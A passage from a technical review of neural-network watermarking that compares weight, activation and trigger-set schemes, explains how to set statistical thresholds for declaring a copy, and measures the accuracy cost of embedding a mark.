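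*Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018), whose team included the developers of DeepSigns, tested both schemes on the same three networks. With either mark, accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point compared with the unmarked network, and in some cases it rose. But the messages were only four bits long, and an unrelated model would match one by luck one time in sixteen. The test is therefore little evidence of how a mark long enough to be useful would affect accuracy. Reading either kind of mark from an unmarked network gave about 50% wrong bits, the rate expected by chance.

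### Training the reader as well

Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025), in *DICTION*, describe all these schemes as extracting some numbers from the network and then projecting them onto a message. DICTION uses activations, as DeepSigns does, but changes both the inputs that produce them and how it reads them.

The owner feeds the network random noise instead of training images, drawing every pixel from a normal distribution. The owner can generate fresh noise for each check and needs to store only the distribution's mean and spread. Because photographs look nothing like noise, the network can learn to carry the mark on noise inputs with little change to how it processes photographs.

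In place of the secret matrix, DICTION uses a second, smaller neural network as the reader. Each round of embedding works as follows.

1. The owner feeds the same noise to the original model, which stays frozen, and to the copy that will carry the mark.
2. The reader learns to output the message when it receives the marked copy's activations, and a random string when it receives the original's.
3. The marked copy trains on its ordinary task while also learning to produce activations from which the reader outputs the message.

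The random string is there to prevent a cheat. A reader trained only on the marked copy could learn to output the message whatever it received, and would then "find" the mark in every model. Bellafqira and Coatrieux compare the arrangement to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to fool another. The comparison is inexact, because here both networks train towards the same message. (RIGA, an earlier scheme for weights, also trains a network as its reader.)

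Bellafqira and Coatrieux embedded 256 bits in four image classifiers and compared DICTION with DeepSigns and ResEncrypt, which marks the weights. Before any attack, they recovered all three messages without error.

| Network and data | Unmarked | DICTION | DeepSigns | ResEncrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 98.06% | 98.06% | 97.73% | 97.57% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 87.17% | 85.65% | 85.18% | 84.98% |
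| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.70% | 91.58% | 91.36% | 90.84% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.16% | 99.10% | 98.75% | 98.68% |

In every row of the table, the model marked with DICTION was the most accurate of the marked models. According to the paper's summary, DICTION lowers accuracy by at most 0.5%, but the small convolutional network lost about 1.5 percentage points.

The DICTION mark also had no wrong bits after further training or after attempts to overwrite it with another mark. DeepSigns had up to 34% wrong bits after further training, but this is weaker evidence against DeepSigns than it seems, because 256 bits is at least twice the capacity that Rouhani and colleagues had reported for it.

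The evidence has a more serious gap on false matches, because the reader learns to reject only one unmarked model, the original. Bellafqira and Coatrieux argue that this training meets the integrity requirement, but we can't tell from their argument how the reader would respond to a network that a stranger trained independently. An owner considering DICTION should test the reader on many such networks.

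Embedding also takes longer than with a fixed matrix, because there are two networks to train. For ResNet-18 it took under six minutes, compared with 49 minutes to train the classifier. For the smallest network it took about two minutes, three-quarters of the original training time.

### Choices for the owner

The owner first has to choose a layer. Nagai and colleagues favour one near the input, because they expect later training to change it less, and people who adapt a network to a new task are less likely to replace it. Fully connected layers near the output are riskier because they are often discarded during adaptation. However, layers near the input can be smaller. In the 2017 network, the earliest layer tested had 576 averages and the latest had 2,304. The choice seems to matter less for DICTION, whose mark survived the attacks in every ResNet-18 layer tested.

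The message must be long enough to rule out a chance match and short enough to leave wide margins. Bellafqira and Coatrieux suggest that a 256-bit message could be a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the owner's identifier. In the 2017 scheme, 256 bits would be less than half the number of averages in even the smallest layer.

The strength λ has no universal setting. Uchida and colleagues and Rouhani and colleagues used 0.01, while Bellafqira and Coatrieux used 1, but their extra terms measure different things. With the cross-entropy term, the gradient for a bit shrinks once its projection is far from zero, so a modest λ can be enough over a long training run. An owner can check how far the projections are from zero, as well as the bits themselves, and raise λ if many projections are close to zero.

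The owner can embed the mark during the original training or afterwards. Uchida and colleagues found that the timing made little difference as long as the network kept training on its task. When they embedded the mark while retraining a finished classifier, the test error was 7.70%, compared with 7.66% for the same retraining without a mark. When they replaced the correct labels with the finished classifier's own predictions, the error was 7.75% with the mark and 7.86% without. A model-sharing platform could therefore mark a model on its owner's behalf without having the labels.

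Writing the mark straight into the finished network cost far more accuracy. Uchida and colleagues tried this while keeping w as close as possible to its original values w₀, by minimising

½‖w − w₀‖² + λE_R(w)

With λ = 1, 32% of the bits were still wrong. With λ = 10, every bit was right, but the test error rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. With λ = 100, the test error reached 13.00%. Nagai and colleagues liken this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses its skill at the first.

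Some schemes write the mark directly into the weights and repair the damage afterwards. Bellafqira and Coatrieux describe one from 2020 that writes the message into secretly chosen weights and then retrains only the others. Sangeeth and colleagues also write the mark first, then retrain at a tenth of the original learning rate. They add a sequence of numbers to a single layer, generated by the rule x_(n+1) = r x_n (1 − x_n). A tiny change in r or the starting value x₀ produces a very different sequence. To verify the mark, they take the difference between the marked and unmarked weights and search for the values of r and x₀ that best reproduce it. The owner must therefore keep a copy of the unmarked weights, which the 2017 scheme does not require.

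## Embedding a mark in the model's answers

An owner who can only query a suspect model needs a mark that shows up in its answers. The usual method is to train the network to give unusual answers to a small collection of secret inputs, called a trigger set.

### Training on secret images

Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label from the classifier's ordinary classes. One abstract image got the label "automobile". They then trained the network on these pairs together with ordinary photographs, using the same loss for both.

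For the smaller datasets, the team tried adding two, four or eight trigger images to each training batch of 100 photographs, and two worked best. They suspected that this had to do with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the average and spread of the current batch. They thought that with more triggers, training focused too much on them and slowed down.

Even with two triggers per batch, the network trains on each trigger many times. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so one pass takes 500 batches and includes each trigger about ten times. Over the experiment's 60 passes, the network trained on each trigger about 600 times and each photograph 60 times.

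Adi and colleagues marked some networks from the start of training and added the triggers to others after ordinary training. Both kinds gave the chosen label for all 100 triggers, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed within half a percentage point of an unmarked network's. Unmarked networks matched about as many labels as chance would produce, 7 of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 1 of 100 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

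### Why the other answers barely change

Large networks can easily memorise a hundred unusual pairs of images and labels. Experiments published in 2016 showed that standard image classifiers could learn random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs.

A classifier can memorise the triggers without disturbing its other answers, because it in effect divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label. Abstract images lie far from most photographs in that space, so training can change the label around them and leave the boundary between cats and dogs roughly where it was. The photographs in every batch help to hold that boundary in place, since any change that makes the model misclassify them raises the loss.

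Before marking, the network also classifies such images with low confidence. MPAI, a standards organisation, gives the example of an image unrelated to any CIFAR-10 class. An unmarked network labels it "frog" with 10% confidence, no better than a guess among ten classes, while the marked network has learned to label it "truck".

The results from Adi and colleagues show that retraining a network on arbitrary examples with changed labels need not significantly harm its performance. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) had argued in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* that even a few such examples would. Mixing in photographs probably prevented the harm, because the procedure Le Merrer and colleagues describe retrains the network on the secret inputs alone. Their warning still matters to an owner who no longer has the training data.

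Because the triggers are separate from ordinary photographs, a thief who trains a new model on the marked model's answers to ordinary photographs may never copy its unusual answers to the triggers. Later schemes such as entangled marks and DAWN try to solve this problem.

### Patterns, noise and unrelated images

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three other kinds of trigger:

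- **Content:** photographs from one class with the same pattern stamped on each, such as the word "TEST".
- **Noise:** ordinary images with the same secret random noise added to each.
- **Unrelated:** images from a different domain, such as cars for a network that classifies animals.

In all three cases, every trigger in the set has the same label, which the owner picks at random.

A stamped pattern gives the owner an unlimited supply of triggers. *Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* explains that the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of memorising a few isolated images, so the owner can stamp new photographs for each check. But a suspect who works out the pattern from a few queries can block every trigger at once.

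*Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) warns that an overly prominent pattern may trigger the same answer in other networks. A very faint pattern is easier to hide, but the suspect may erase it by compressing or blurring incoming images.

Using unrelated images avoids teaching the network wrong answers about the things it is meant to recognise, but these images look out of place among a service's normal queries.

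Later schemes are designed to make triggers less noticeable. *ComMark* (2025) uses compressed images as triggers and compares them with earlier designs that join two ordinary images or hide a logo inside one.

### Images near the decision boundary

Two accurate networks will agree about a clearly written 9, but may disagree about one that looks almost like an 8. Le Merrer and colleagues use such borderline cases as triggers in a method they call frontier stitching. They create them by altering ordinary images:

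x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(w, x, y))

J is the loss of a network with weights w on image x, whose correct label is y. The formula shifts each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the network then misclassifies the altered image, that image is an adversarial example.

For a set of 100 triggers, the owner collects 50 altered images that the network now gets wrong and 50 that it still gets right. The owner then retrains the network until it classifies all 100 correctly. Including the images it already gets right limits how far the decision boundaries move while training corrects the others.

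To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 images and declares a match if it gets fewer than 42 wrong. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked network has an even chance of getting each image right, which would produce a false match about 4% of the time.

That assumption is the weak point, because the answers that identify a marked network are correct ones. In tests on handwritten digits, some unmarked networks passed when ε was 0.025 or 0.1. None passed at 0.5, but if pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, that value shifts each pixel by half the full range. Lukas and colleagues also point out that developers sometimes train networks on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool, which could raise an independent network's score without any copying.

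BlackMarks, by Chen and colleagues, uses similar images to carry a message of several bits.

1. The owner averages the network's output scores for each class and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the classes into two groups. Any answer from one group counts as 0 and any answer from the other as 1. On CIFAR-10, the groups might turn out to be animals and vehicles.
2. For each bit of the message, the owner takes an image from the matching group and alters it until the network assigns it to a class in the other group. To carry a 0, for example, the owner might alter a picture of a cat until the network labels it "lorry".
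3. The owner retrains the network to label the altered images correctly. An extra term in the loss penalises answers from the wrong group.
4. The owner starts with ten times as many altered images as the message needs. From these, the owner keeps only images that the marked network gets right and that the original network and three retrained versions of it get wrong.

To read the message, the owner queries the suspect model and converts each label into a bit. Chen and colleagues accept a match only if every bit is correct.

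Chen and colleagues tested messages of up to 50 bits, and no unmarked network reproduced one perfectly. But one unmarked classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection used here with 1,000 classes, got 49 of 50 bits right. Such a near miss is to be expected, because the correct labels of the images encode the message and any network that the alterations don't fool will return it. The screening in step 4 offers limited protection, because all the unmarked networks it uses descend from the owner's original. Requiring a perfect match avoids false accusations, but, as they acknowledge, a thief can then escape by changing a single bit.

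*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* avoids this difficulty by using a separate backdoor for each bit. For image classifiers, it uses ten rectangular noise patterns, each in its own fixed position. The owner tests each pattern on a set of images and counts its bit as present if the model gives the chosen answer often enough. One wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily change the message.

### Random labels or one shared label

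The choice of labels affects how much a match proves. Suppose an owner marks a ten-class network with 100 triggers that all contain the same noise and all have the label "bird". If a stranger's network gives every image with that noise the same answer, there is a one in ten chance that the owner picked that answer as the label. The stranger's network would then match all 100 labels through a single coincidence.

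If the owner instead drew the 100 labels independently at random, the stranger's network would still answer "bird" every time but match only about ten of them. The chance of matching 50 or more is below one in 10²³. This calculation doesn't depend on how the stranger's network behaves, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw. It holds only if the owner committed to the labels before seeing the suspect model, as Adi and colleagues require.

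Lukas and colleagues measured how unmarked networks respond to these kinds of triggers. For each scheme, they generated 100 trigger sets of 100 images and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks. The table gives the score they estimated an unmarked network would exceed only 5% of the time. Where the score depended on a scheme's settings, the table gives the highest.

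| Scheme | Labels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (Zhang and colleagues) | One shared label | 7% | 0.2% |
| Unrelated (Zhang and colleagues) | One shared label | 15% | 0.7% |
| Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | Independent random labels | 15% | 0.7% |
| Noise (Zhang and colleagues) | One shared label | 49% | 2.3% |
| Frontier stitching | Correct labels | 53% | 72% |
| BlackMarks | Any label in the correct group | 62% | 81% |

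With ten classes and independent labels, an unmarked network should match 10% of the labels on average and exceed 15% about one time in twenty. The measurement for abstract images agrees. The figure for noise is far higher, probably because unmarked networks tend to give many noisy images the same answer, as in the example. Stamped patterns score low because an unmarked network can often still recognise the object under the stamp.

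Unrelated images with a shared label did as well as abstract images with random labels. A shared label can therefore be safe if the triggers are varied enough that unmarked networks give them different answers. The owner would have to test for this, whereas independent random labels guarantee safety.

Random labels also protect the triggers an owner holds back for a later hearing. Adi and colleagues note that revealing some trigger-label pairs gives no information about the others.

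### The owner's choices

1. **Number of triggers.** With ten classes and random labels, a test that allows 10% wrong answers needs only 22 triggers to push the chance of a lucky match below one in a trillion. (This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on runs of luck that Adi and colleagues also use.) A set of 100 leaves room for damage to the mark and for inputs held in reserve. Too many triggers will eventually hurt accuracy. In one of the networks that Le Merrer and colleagues tested, the average loss was 0.4% with 20 triggers and 0.8% with 100.
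2. **Source of the triggers.** An owner who expects only one or two disputes can use a fixed set of abstract images. For repeated checks, *Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* describes triggers that the owner can compute from a secret key. The owner blends two ordinary images and feeds the key and the blend's average colours into a hash function, which scrambles them into 16 pixel positions. The owner then turns those pixels white.
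3. **Labels.** Independent random labels are the safest default. If a trigger image has a correct label, the owner should exclude it from the draw, or an honest network will match it by being accurate. The key-based scheme instead calculates each label from the positions of the white pixels, so the owner doesn't need to store a list.
4. **Time of embedding.** Adi and colleagues found that marks present from the start of training held up better when someone later retrained the network. Marking a finished network is cheaper. In the tests by Lukas and colleagues, adding a mark of the kinds proposed by Adi or Zhang took about 20% of the original training time on CIFAR-10 and under 2% on ImageNet. Frontier stitching and BlackMarks need a trained network before the owner can even make the triggers.

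### The objection that a backdoor is a weakness

A trigger set relies on the same technique as the backdoors attackers use to make networks fail on command. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Explanation as a Watermark* that such marks leave the released model with wrong answers that a malicious person could control.

This objection is strong against reusable patterns but fairly weak against isolated, unrelated images. Someone who discovers a stamped pattern may be able to add it to many other images and force the owner's chosen answer. If the network reads road signs, a sticker with the pattern might be enough. Someone who discovers the 100 abstract images gains much less, because those images have no correct label.

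Frontier stitching and BlackMarks largely avoid the problem by teaching the network correct answers. BlackMarks also made networks somewhat harder to fool. On one standard kind of adversarial example, a digit classifier's accuracy rose from 59% to 75%, although the gains on CIFAR-10 were at most three percentage points. But correct answers are poor evidence of copying, because unmarked networks also score highly. A harmless mark needs some other behaviour that independent networks are unlikely to share.

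Some schemes embed a mark without changing the label. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MOVE, in which the owner alters the style of some training images but keeps their labels. Shao and colleagues put the mark in feature attributions, which explain a model's answer by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to it. LIME, a common tool for this, hides different patches of an image, records how the model's output changes and fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. The owner trains the model so that these weights carry a message when the input is a trigger.

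*StealthMark* (2026) applies this idea to medical segmentation models, which outline structures such as organs in scans. A trigger changes how uncertain the model is without changing the final outline. The owner first runs a detector that recognises this response, then uses LIME to calculate a weight for each patch of the image. Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 produces a QR code that identifies the owner.

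The QR code makes the result easy to show to a judge, but it appears only when the detector recognises the response. Its value as evidence therefore depends on how often the detector wrongly recognises responses from unmarked models. The method also needs outputs that show the model's uncertainty, so a suspect could block the check by returning only the finished outline. In addition, LIME needs many queries for each image.

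## Setting the threshold for a match

A suspect model that matches 20 of an owner's 100 triggers might be a copy with a damaged mark or an unrelated model that matched them by chance. To tell these apart, the verifier starts from the null hypothesis that someone trained the suspect independently, without the owner's model or key, and calculates the probability that such a model would match at least 20 triggers. If that probability is small enough, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis and declares a match. The false-match rate is the probability that an independent model reaches the decision threshold.

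Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, set out the calculation for trigger sets. They study classifiers that store one long vector for each class, but the same arithmetic applies to neural networks. Suppose an independent model has probability p of matching each of N triggers, and that the triggers don't influence each other. The chance of m or more matches is

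P(M ≥ m) = Σ_(j=m…N) C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−j)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of N. This sum is called a binomial tail.

With ten classes, p should be one in ten. Adi and colleagues justified this by assuming that an unmarked model labels meaningless images uniformly at random, which is doubtful because real networks predict some classes more often than others. Poursiami and colleagues instead rely on the owner choosing the labels at random, which makes the chance of a match one in ten however the network behaves (see the previous section).

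They checked the formula by running 36,000 tests per dataset on unmarked models and on models marked with other keys. For 50 triggers and ten classes, the formula predicts that 0.935% of such tests will produce 11 or more matches. The measured rates were 0.925% on handwritten digits and 0.966% on pictures of clothing.

### Two worked examples

Take 100 triggers with independent random labels from ten classes. An independent model will match ten on average.

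| Matches required | False-match rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 7.3% |
| 16 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.20% |
| 27 | 1.2 in a million |
| 28 | 0.35 in a million |

The owner therefore needs 16 matches to bring the probability of getting that many by chance below 5%, and 28 to bring it below one in a million. If the owner excludes each image's correct label from the draw, the chance of a match can rise to one in nine, and the one-in-a-million threshold rises to 29. Chance matches are rarer when there are more classes, so with 1,000 classes, five matches out of 100 are enough to get below one in a million.

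For a 256-bit message in the weights, p is one half. In the 2017 scheme by Uchida and colleagues, each row of the secret matrix is as likely as its negative, so each bit read from an unrelated network is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the network's weights. Such a network will get 128 bits right on average. It will get at least 142 right (55.5%) about 4.6% of the time, and at least 167 (65.2%) about 0.6 times in a million. The chance of getting 243 right, the score in this report's first example, is about 2 in 10⁵⁶.

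A longer mark also tolerates more damage. At a false-match probability of one in a million, the owner of a 256-bit mark can accept 89 wrong bits (35%), while the owner of a 32-bit mark can accept only two (6%).

### Where the formula gives the wrong odds

The formula fails if the triggers are not independent. *DeepTracer* (2025) gives all its triggers the same target label but treats them as independent trials when it calculates the false-match rate. In the previous section's example of 100 noise triggers all labelled "bird", a stranger's network had a one in ten chance of a perfect score, but the formula would give one in 10¹⁰⁰.

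Weaker dependence also matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two triggers, the variance of the number of matches is

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 100 triggers, p = 0.1 and no correlation, the standard deviation is 3. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 9.9, so a score of 28, which looked like a one-in-a-million event, is less than two standard deviations above the average.

The assumed value of p can also be badly wrong. One unmarked network matched 49 of 50 BlackMarks bits, a result that coin flips would equal or beat only about once in 22 trillion attempts. On handwritten digits, all six unmarked networks that Chen and colleagues tested matched between 74% and 92% of the bits.

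One remedy is to measure p. Chistyakova and Pautov (2025) do this in *ActiveMark* for a 32-bit mark in general-purpose image networks, accepting a message with up to five wrong bits. The false-match rate for one image would be 0.0057% if independent models got half the bits right, but 0.28%, about 50 times higher, if they got 60% right. Because the result is so sensitive to p, Chistyakova and Pautov estimate the rate from a sample of independent models and use the upper end of a confidence interval. They still assume that the test images behave independently, although the same trained decoder reads all of them.

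### Measuring thresholds on unmarked models

Lukas and colleagues found that many watermarking papers gave no method for deriving a threshold, so they measured thresholds for eleven schemes. They tested 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models, fitted a normal distribution to each scheme's scores, and set the threshold at p = 0.05. The previous section gave six of these thresholds, and the table compares Adi's with three others.

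| Scheme | What the score measures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Share of random labels matched | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Uchida | Share of bits matched | 0.580 | 0.582 |
| Entangled marks | Share of triggers given one chosen label | 0.052 | 0.164 |
| DeepMarks | Correlation with the owner's code | 0.396 | 0.318 |

The first two rows agree closely with theory. In a normal distribution, 5% of scores lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. For random labels on CIFAR-10, this puts the threshold at 10 + 1.645 × 3, or about 14.9 matches out of 100. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so chance matches are much rarer and the threshold is far lower. Uchida's threshold barely changes because a bit has two possible values however many classes the network has. For 100 bits, the theoretical threshold is 50 + 1.645 × 5, or about 58.2.

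For entangled marks, the ImageNet threshold is higher even though ImageNet has more classes. This scheme stamps a small square on photographs from one class and labels them as a similar class. In the ImageNet test, it labelled tiger sharks as "hammerhead". Unmarked networks probably confuse these two classes fairly often, with or without the square, which would explain the higher threshold. The DeepMarks figures use a different scale, from −1 to 1, so a threshold below 0.5 is not a problem.

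The normal distribution is a poor approximation when chance produces very few matches. With 100 triggers, a threshold of 0.007 is less than one match, so a single match passes. Under the binomial formula, 9.5% of independent models would pass, nearly twice the intended rate.

Measurement also requires many models. If an owner tests one key on 30 independent models and none match, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). With six models, it could be 39%. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million models. Testing 100 keys on each model provides more scores, but it doesn't show how a new model might behave. A measured threshold is adequate for a false-match rate of 5%, but for a rate of one in a million it depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. Random labels or a random matrix avoid this problem because the owner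 knows the odds of a false match in advance.

The unmarked models should also resemble the suspect, because ordinary similarity can look like copying when they differ too much from it. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for copying without a watermark by checking whether a suspect agrees with the owner's model more often than with any of several unrelated control models. They warn that models trained on similar data can behave alike even when neither was derived from the other.

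### Accusing one model or scanning a thousand

Lukas and colleagues used a 5% false-match rate to compare schemes in an experiment, which is reasonable for that purpose. It is too lax for an accusation, because the test would wrongly flag one innocent developer in twenty. Nikolić and colleagues note that a false positive can lead to legal action, or force developers to withdraw a model and train another. Recent schemes are often stricter. *Cert-LAS* (2026), which concerns image generators, describes two earlier methods that set their thresholds for a false-match rate of one in a million.

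The problem grows when an owner scans many models. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models from a sharing site, and five of them are copies. At a 5% false-match rate, the scan will flag about 50 innocent models. Even if it also catches all five copies, only about one flagged model in eleven will be a copy. The chance that a flagged model is innocent is therefore about 91%, far higher than the 5% chance that an innocent model is flagged.

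An owner who tests many models can use the Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy that divides the acceptable false-match rate by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (2025) uses it to detect changes in language models. To keep the chance of any false match in 1,000 tests below one in a million, each test must have a false-match rate below one in a billion. With 100 random labels and ten classes, this raises the threshold only from 28 matches to 33. The correction works even if the models resemble each other, as they might if many derive from the same public model.

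Each key counts as a separate test too. An owner who gives 50 customers different marks and checks 1,000 models for all of them makes 50,000 comparisons. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) gave 100 users' copies of a CIFAR-10 model different labels for the same 100 triggers, then scored each copy against the other users' labels. The average score was 10.04%, but the highest was 23%. An independent model would reach 23 matches about once in 8,800 tests. The experiment made 9,900 such comparisons, so one score that high is about what chance predicts.

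The owner can also scan models with some of the triggers and then test any flagged models on triggers held in reserve. If the owner calculates the odds from the second test alone, the only correction needed is for the number of models flagged.

### Missed copies and false accusations

A strict threshold protects innocent developers but misses more damaged copies. Suppose a thief has weakened a mark so that the copy gives the chosen label for each trigger only 30% of the time. With 100 triggers and ten classes, the owner faces these choices:

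| Matches required | False-match rate | Chance of missing the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0% | Under 0.1% |
| 28 | 0.35 in a million | 30% |
| 33 | 0.3 in a billion | 71% |

The same mark looks robust at the first threshold and fragile at the last. Using more triggers can reduce both kinds of error. With 200 triggers, the owner needs 44 matches for a false-match rate below one in a million, and would miss the same copy about 0.5% of the time. This assumes that the model can learn the extra triggers equally well.

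Experiments by Le Merrer and colleagues show how much a robustness result can depend on the threshold. They tried to overwrite the marks in three kinds of digit classifier by retraining them on 1,000 new adversarial examples. After this, the marked models averaged 18, 28 and 37 errors respectively on their 100 triggers. With a limit of 42 errors, the test still recognised every copy of the first two kinds and 88% of the third.

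If unmarked networks had an independent 50% chance of giving the expected label for each of these triggers, the test could allow at most 26 errors while keeping the false-match rate below one in a million. It would then miss nearly all copies of the third kind and probably more than half of the second, even though the copies and the attack would be the same.

### What a verification report should state

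A judge needs enough detail to repeat the calculation and challenge its assumptions. A verification report should state:

- **The key:** how the owner generated it, and what proves that the owner fixed it before seeing the suspect model. The false-match rate covers only luck, not a key that someone chose because it matched.
- **The score:** the number of triggers or bits tested, the number that matched, and any the owner left out.
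- **The threshold:** the exact score required, and when the owner chose it. Le Merrer and colleagues describe 42 as the maximum number of errors tolerated, but their algorithm accepts only scores below 42. On their coin-flip assumption, the false-match rate is 6.7% if 42 errors pass and 4.4% if they don't.
- **The false-match rate:** whether the owner calculated or measured it. A calculation should explain why p is correct and why the triggers are independent. A measurement should list the unmarked models, their architectures and training data, and the number of keys tested.
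- **The search:** how many models and keys the owner tried, including those that didn't match, and how the threshold allows for them.
- **The miss rate:** how often the test fails to recognise known copies at this same threshold, and what changes those copies had undergone.

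## Measuring lost accuracy and detectability

A false-match rate measures how often the owner's test wrongly finds the mark in other people's models. The owner also needs to know how much the mark lowers their own model's accuracy and whether a thief could detect it. Measuring either one requires comparing marked models with unmarked ones.

### How much accuracy a mark costs

The usual measurement is the difference in accuracy on a set of test images. Adi and colleagues reported these figures for networks marked with 100 abstract images:

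| Dataset | Unmarked | Marked from the start | Marked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% |

The marked networks did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100, but all four differences are small enough to be luck. If a network's true accuracy is p and the test has n images, its score has a standard error of

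√(p(1 − p) / n)

Each of these datasets has 10,000 test images, so the standard error of the unmarked network's accuracy is 0.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on CIFAR-100. For two networks tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger. Chance alone would then often produce gaps of up to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, and the largest gap in the table is 0.39.

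Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more sensitive, because images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that, of n test images, the unmarked network alone classifies b correctly and the marked network alone classifies c correctly. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(b + c) / n. If b + c were 500, a gap would have to exceed 44 images to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest gain in the table is 39 images. If b + c were 100, a gap of 20 images would be enough. An owner should therefore report b and c along with both accuracies.

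Accuracy also varies with the random starting point of training, even when the data are the same, and a larger test set does not remove this variation. Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) measured it by training more than 1,000 networks for their paper on *RIGA*, a scheme that marks the weights. The ranges in brackets cover 95% of the networks.

| Task | Unmarked | Marked with 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 97.92% (97.21–98.32) | 97.80% (96.97–98.57) |
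| Classifying faces by gender | 95.05% (94.74–95.96) | 96.15% (95.02–96.72) |
| Judging the tone of food reviews | 83.89% (82.72–84.55) | 83.33% (82.40–84.32) |

Two unmarked networks can thus differ by more than a point. Comparing one marked network with one unmarked network therefore can't reveal a loss of half a point, but comparing averages over this many networks can. The 0.56-point loss on food reviews is probably real, even though Wang and Kerschbaum say RIGA doesn't affect accuracy.

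The gain of 1.1 points on faces is probably real as well, but it doesn't mean that marks improve networks. Wang and Kerschbaum explain that their extra loss terms acted as regularisers, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. The unmarked networks had no regulariser, so a fairer baseline would have included an ordinary one.

Lukas and colleagues found that most of the schemes they tested lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepMarks reduced it the least, while DeepSigns reduced it by more than three points on ImageNet. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so sampling error explains only about half a point there. The DeepSigns loss is far too large to be chance. The one-point losses are harder to interpret because they exceed the sampling error but are no larger than the differences Wang and Kerschbaum saw between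 unmarked networks. The tested schemes included Adi's, whose developers had found no such loss on CIFAR-10.

Some losses of accuracy are large enough to be clear without a statistical test. In their 2018 comparison, Chen and colleagues marked a CIFAR-10 classifier by frontier stitching with 20 triggers, and its accuracy fell from 91.42% to 77.0%. They attributed the drop to retraining on the triggers alone. The three other black-box schemes barely lowered the same classifier's accuracy.

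The same comparison shows how much the measured change in accuracy depends on the baseline. For a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, it lists an unmarked accuracy of 80.60% beside two of the schemes and 78.47% beside the other two. A version of DeepSigns that uses triggers scored 81.48%, which is 3.0 points above the baseline listed beside it but 0.9 above the other.

Some recent papers give margins of error. Altınay, İşler and Erkin (2025), in *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking*, report accuracies of 82.91 ± 0.19% for unmarked networks, 82.79 ± 0.17% for the best of their methods and 82.44 ± 0.39% for an earlier scheme. They call their result an improvement on the earlier scheme, but the gap of 0.35 points is smaller than that scheme's margin of error. The figures do support the weaker claim that the new mark reduces accuracy only slightly.

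### What average accuracy hides

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. In Adi's CIFAR-10 test, the unmarked network got 658 images wrong and the network marked from the start of training got 619 wrong, so the two could have given different answers on anywhere from 39 to 1,277 images. A customer whose product relies on the old answers might care more about these differences than about overall accuracy.

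*An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) therefore defines utility by agreement, input by input:

1 − (1/|E|) Σ δ(M(x), M_w(x)) ≤ Δ₁

Here E is the test set, and δ is 1 if the unmarked model M and the marked model M_w give the same answer to x, and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of answers that changed, and Δ₁ is the largest share the owner will accept. Two unmarked networks trained from different starting points also disagree on some images, so the owner should first measure how often they do and use that rate to set Δ₁.

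Average accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, so a network that could no longer recognise tiger sharks would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy. Marks made by stamping a pattern on photographs from one class and labelling them as another could plausibly cause such damage. The owner should test those two classes separately, and with more images than the standard test provides, because with 50 images and 75% accuracy the standard error is six percentage points.

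A mark may also affect calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Training a network to give arbitrary labels with high confidence could make it overconfident on other inputs without changing its top label, so its accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy on clean test photographs also doesn't measure how well the network classifies blurred, noisy or deliberately altered ones. Frontier stitching and BlackMarks train on altered images, so an owner who uses either should test whether the mark has changed how the network classifies such images.

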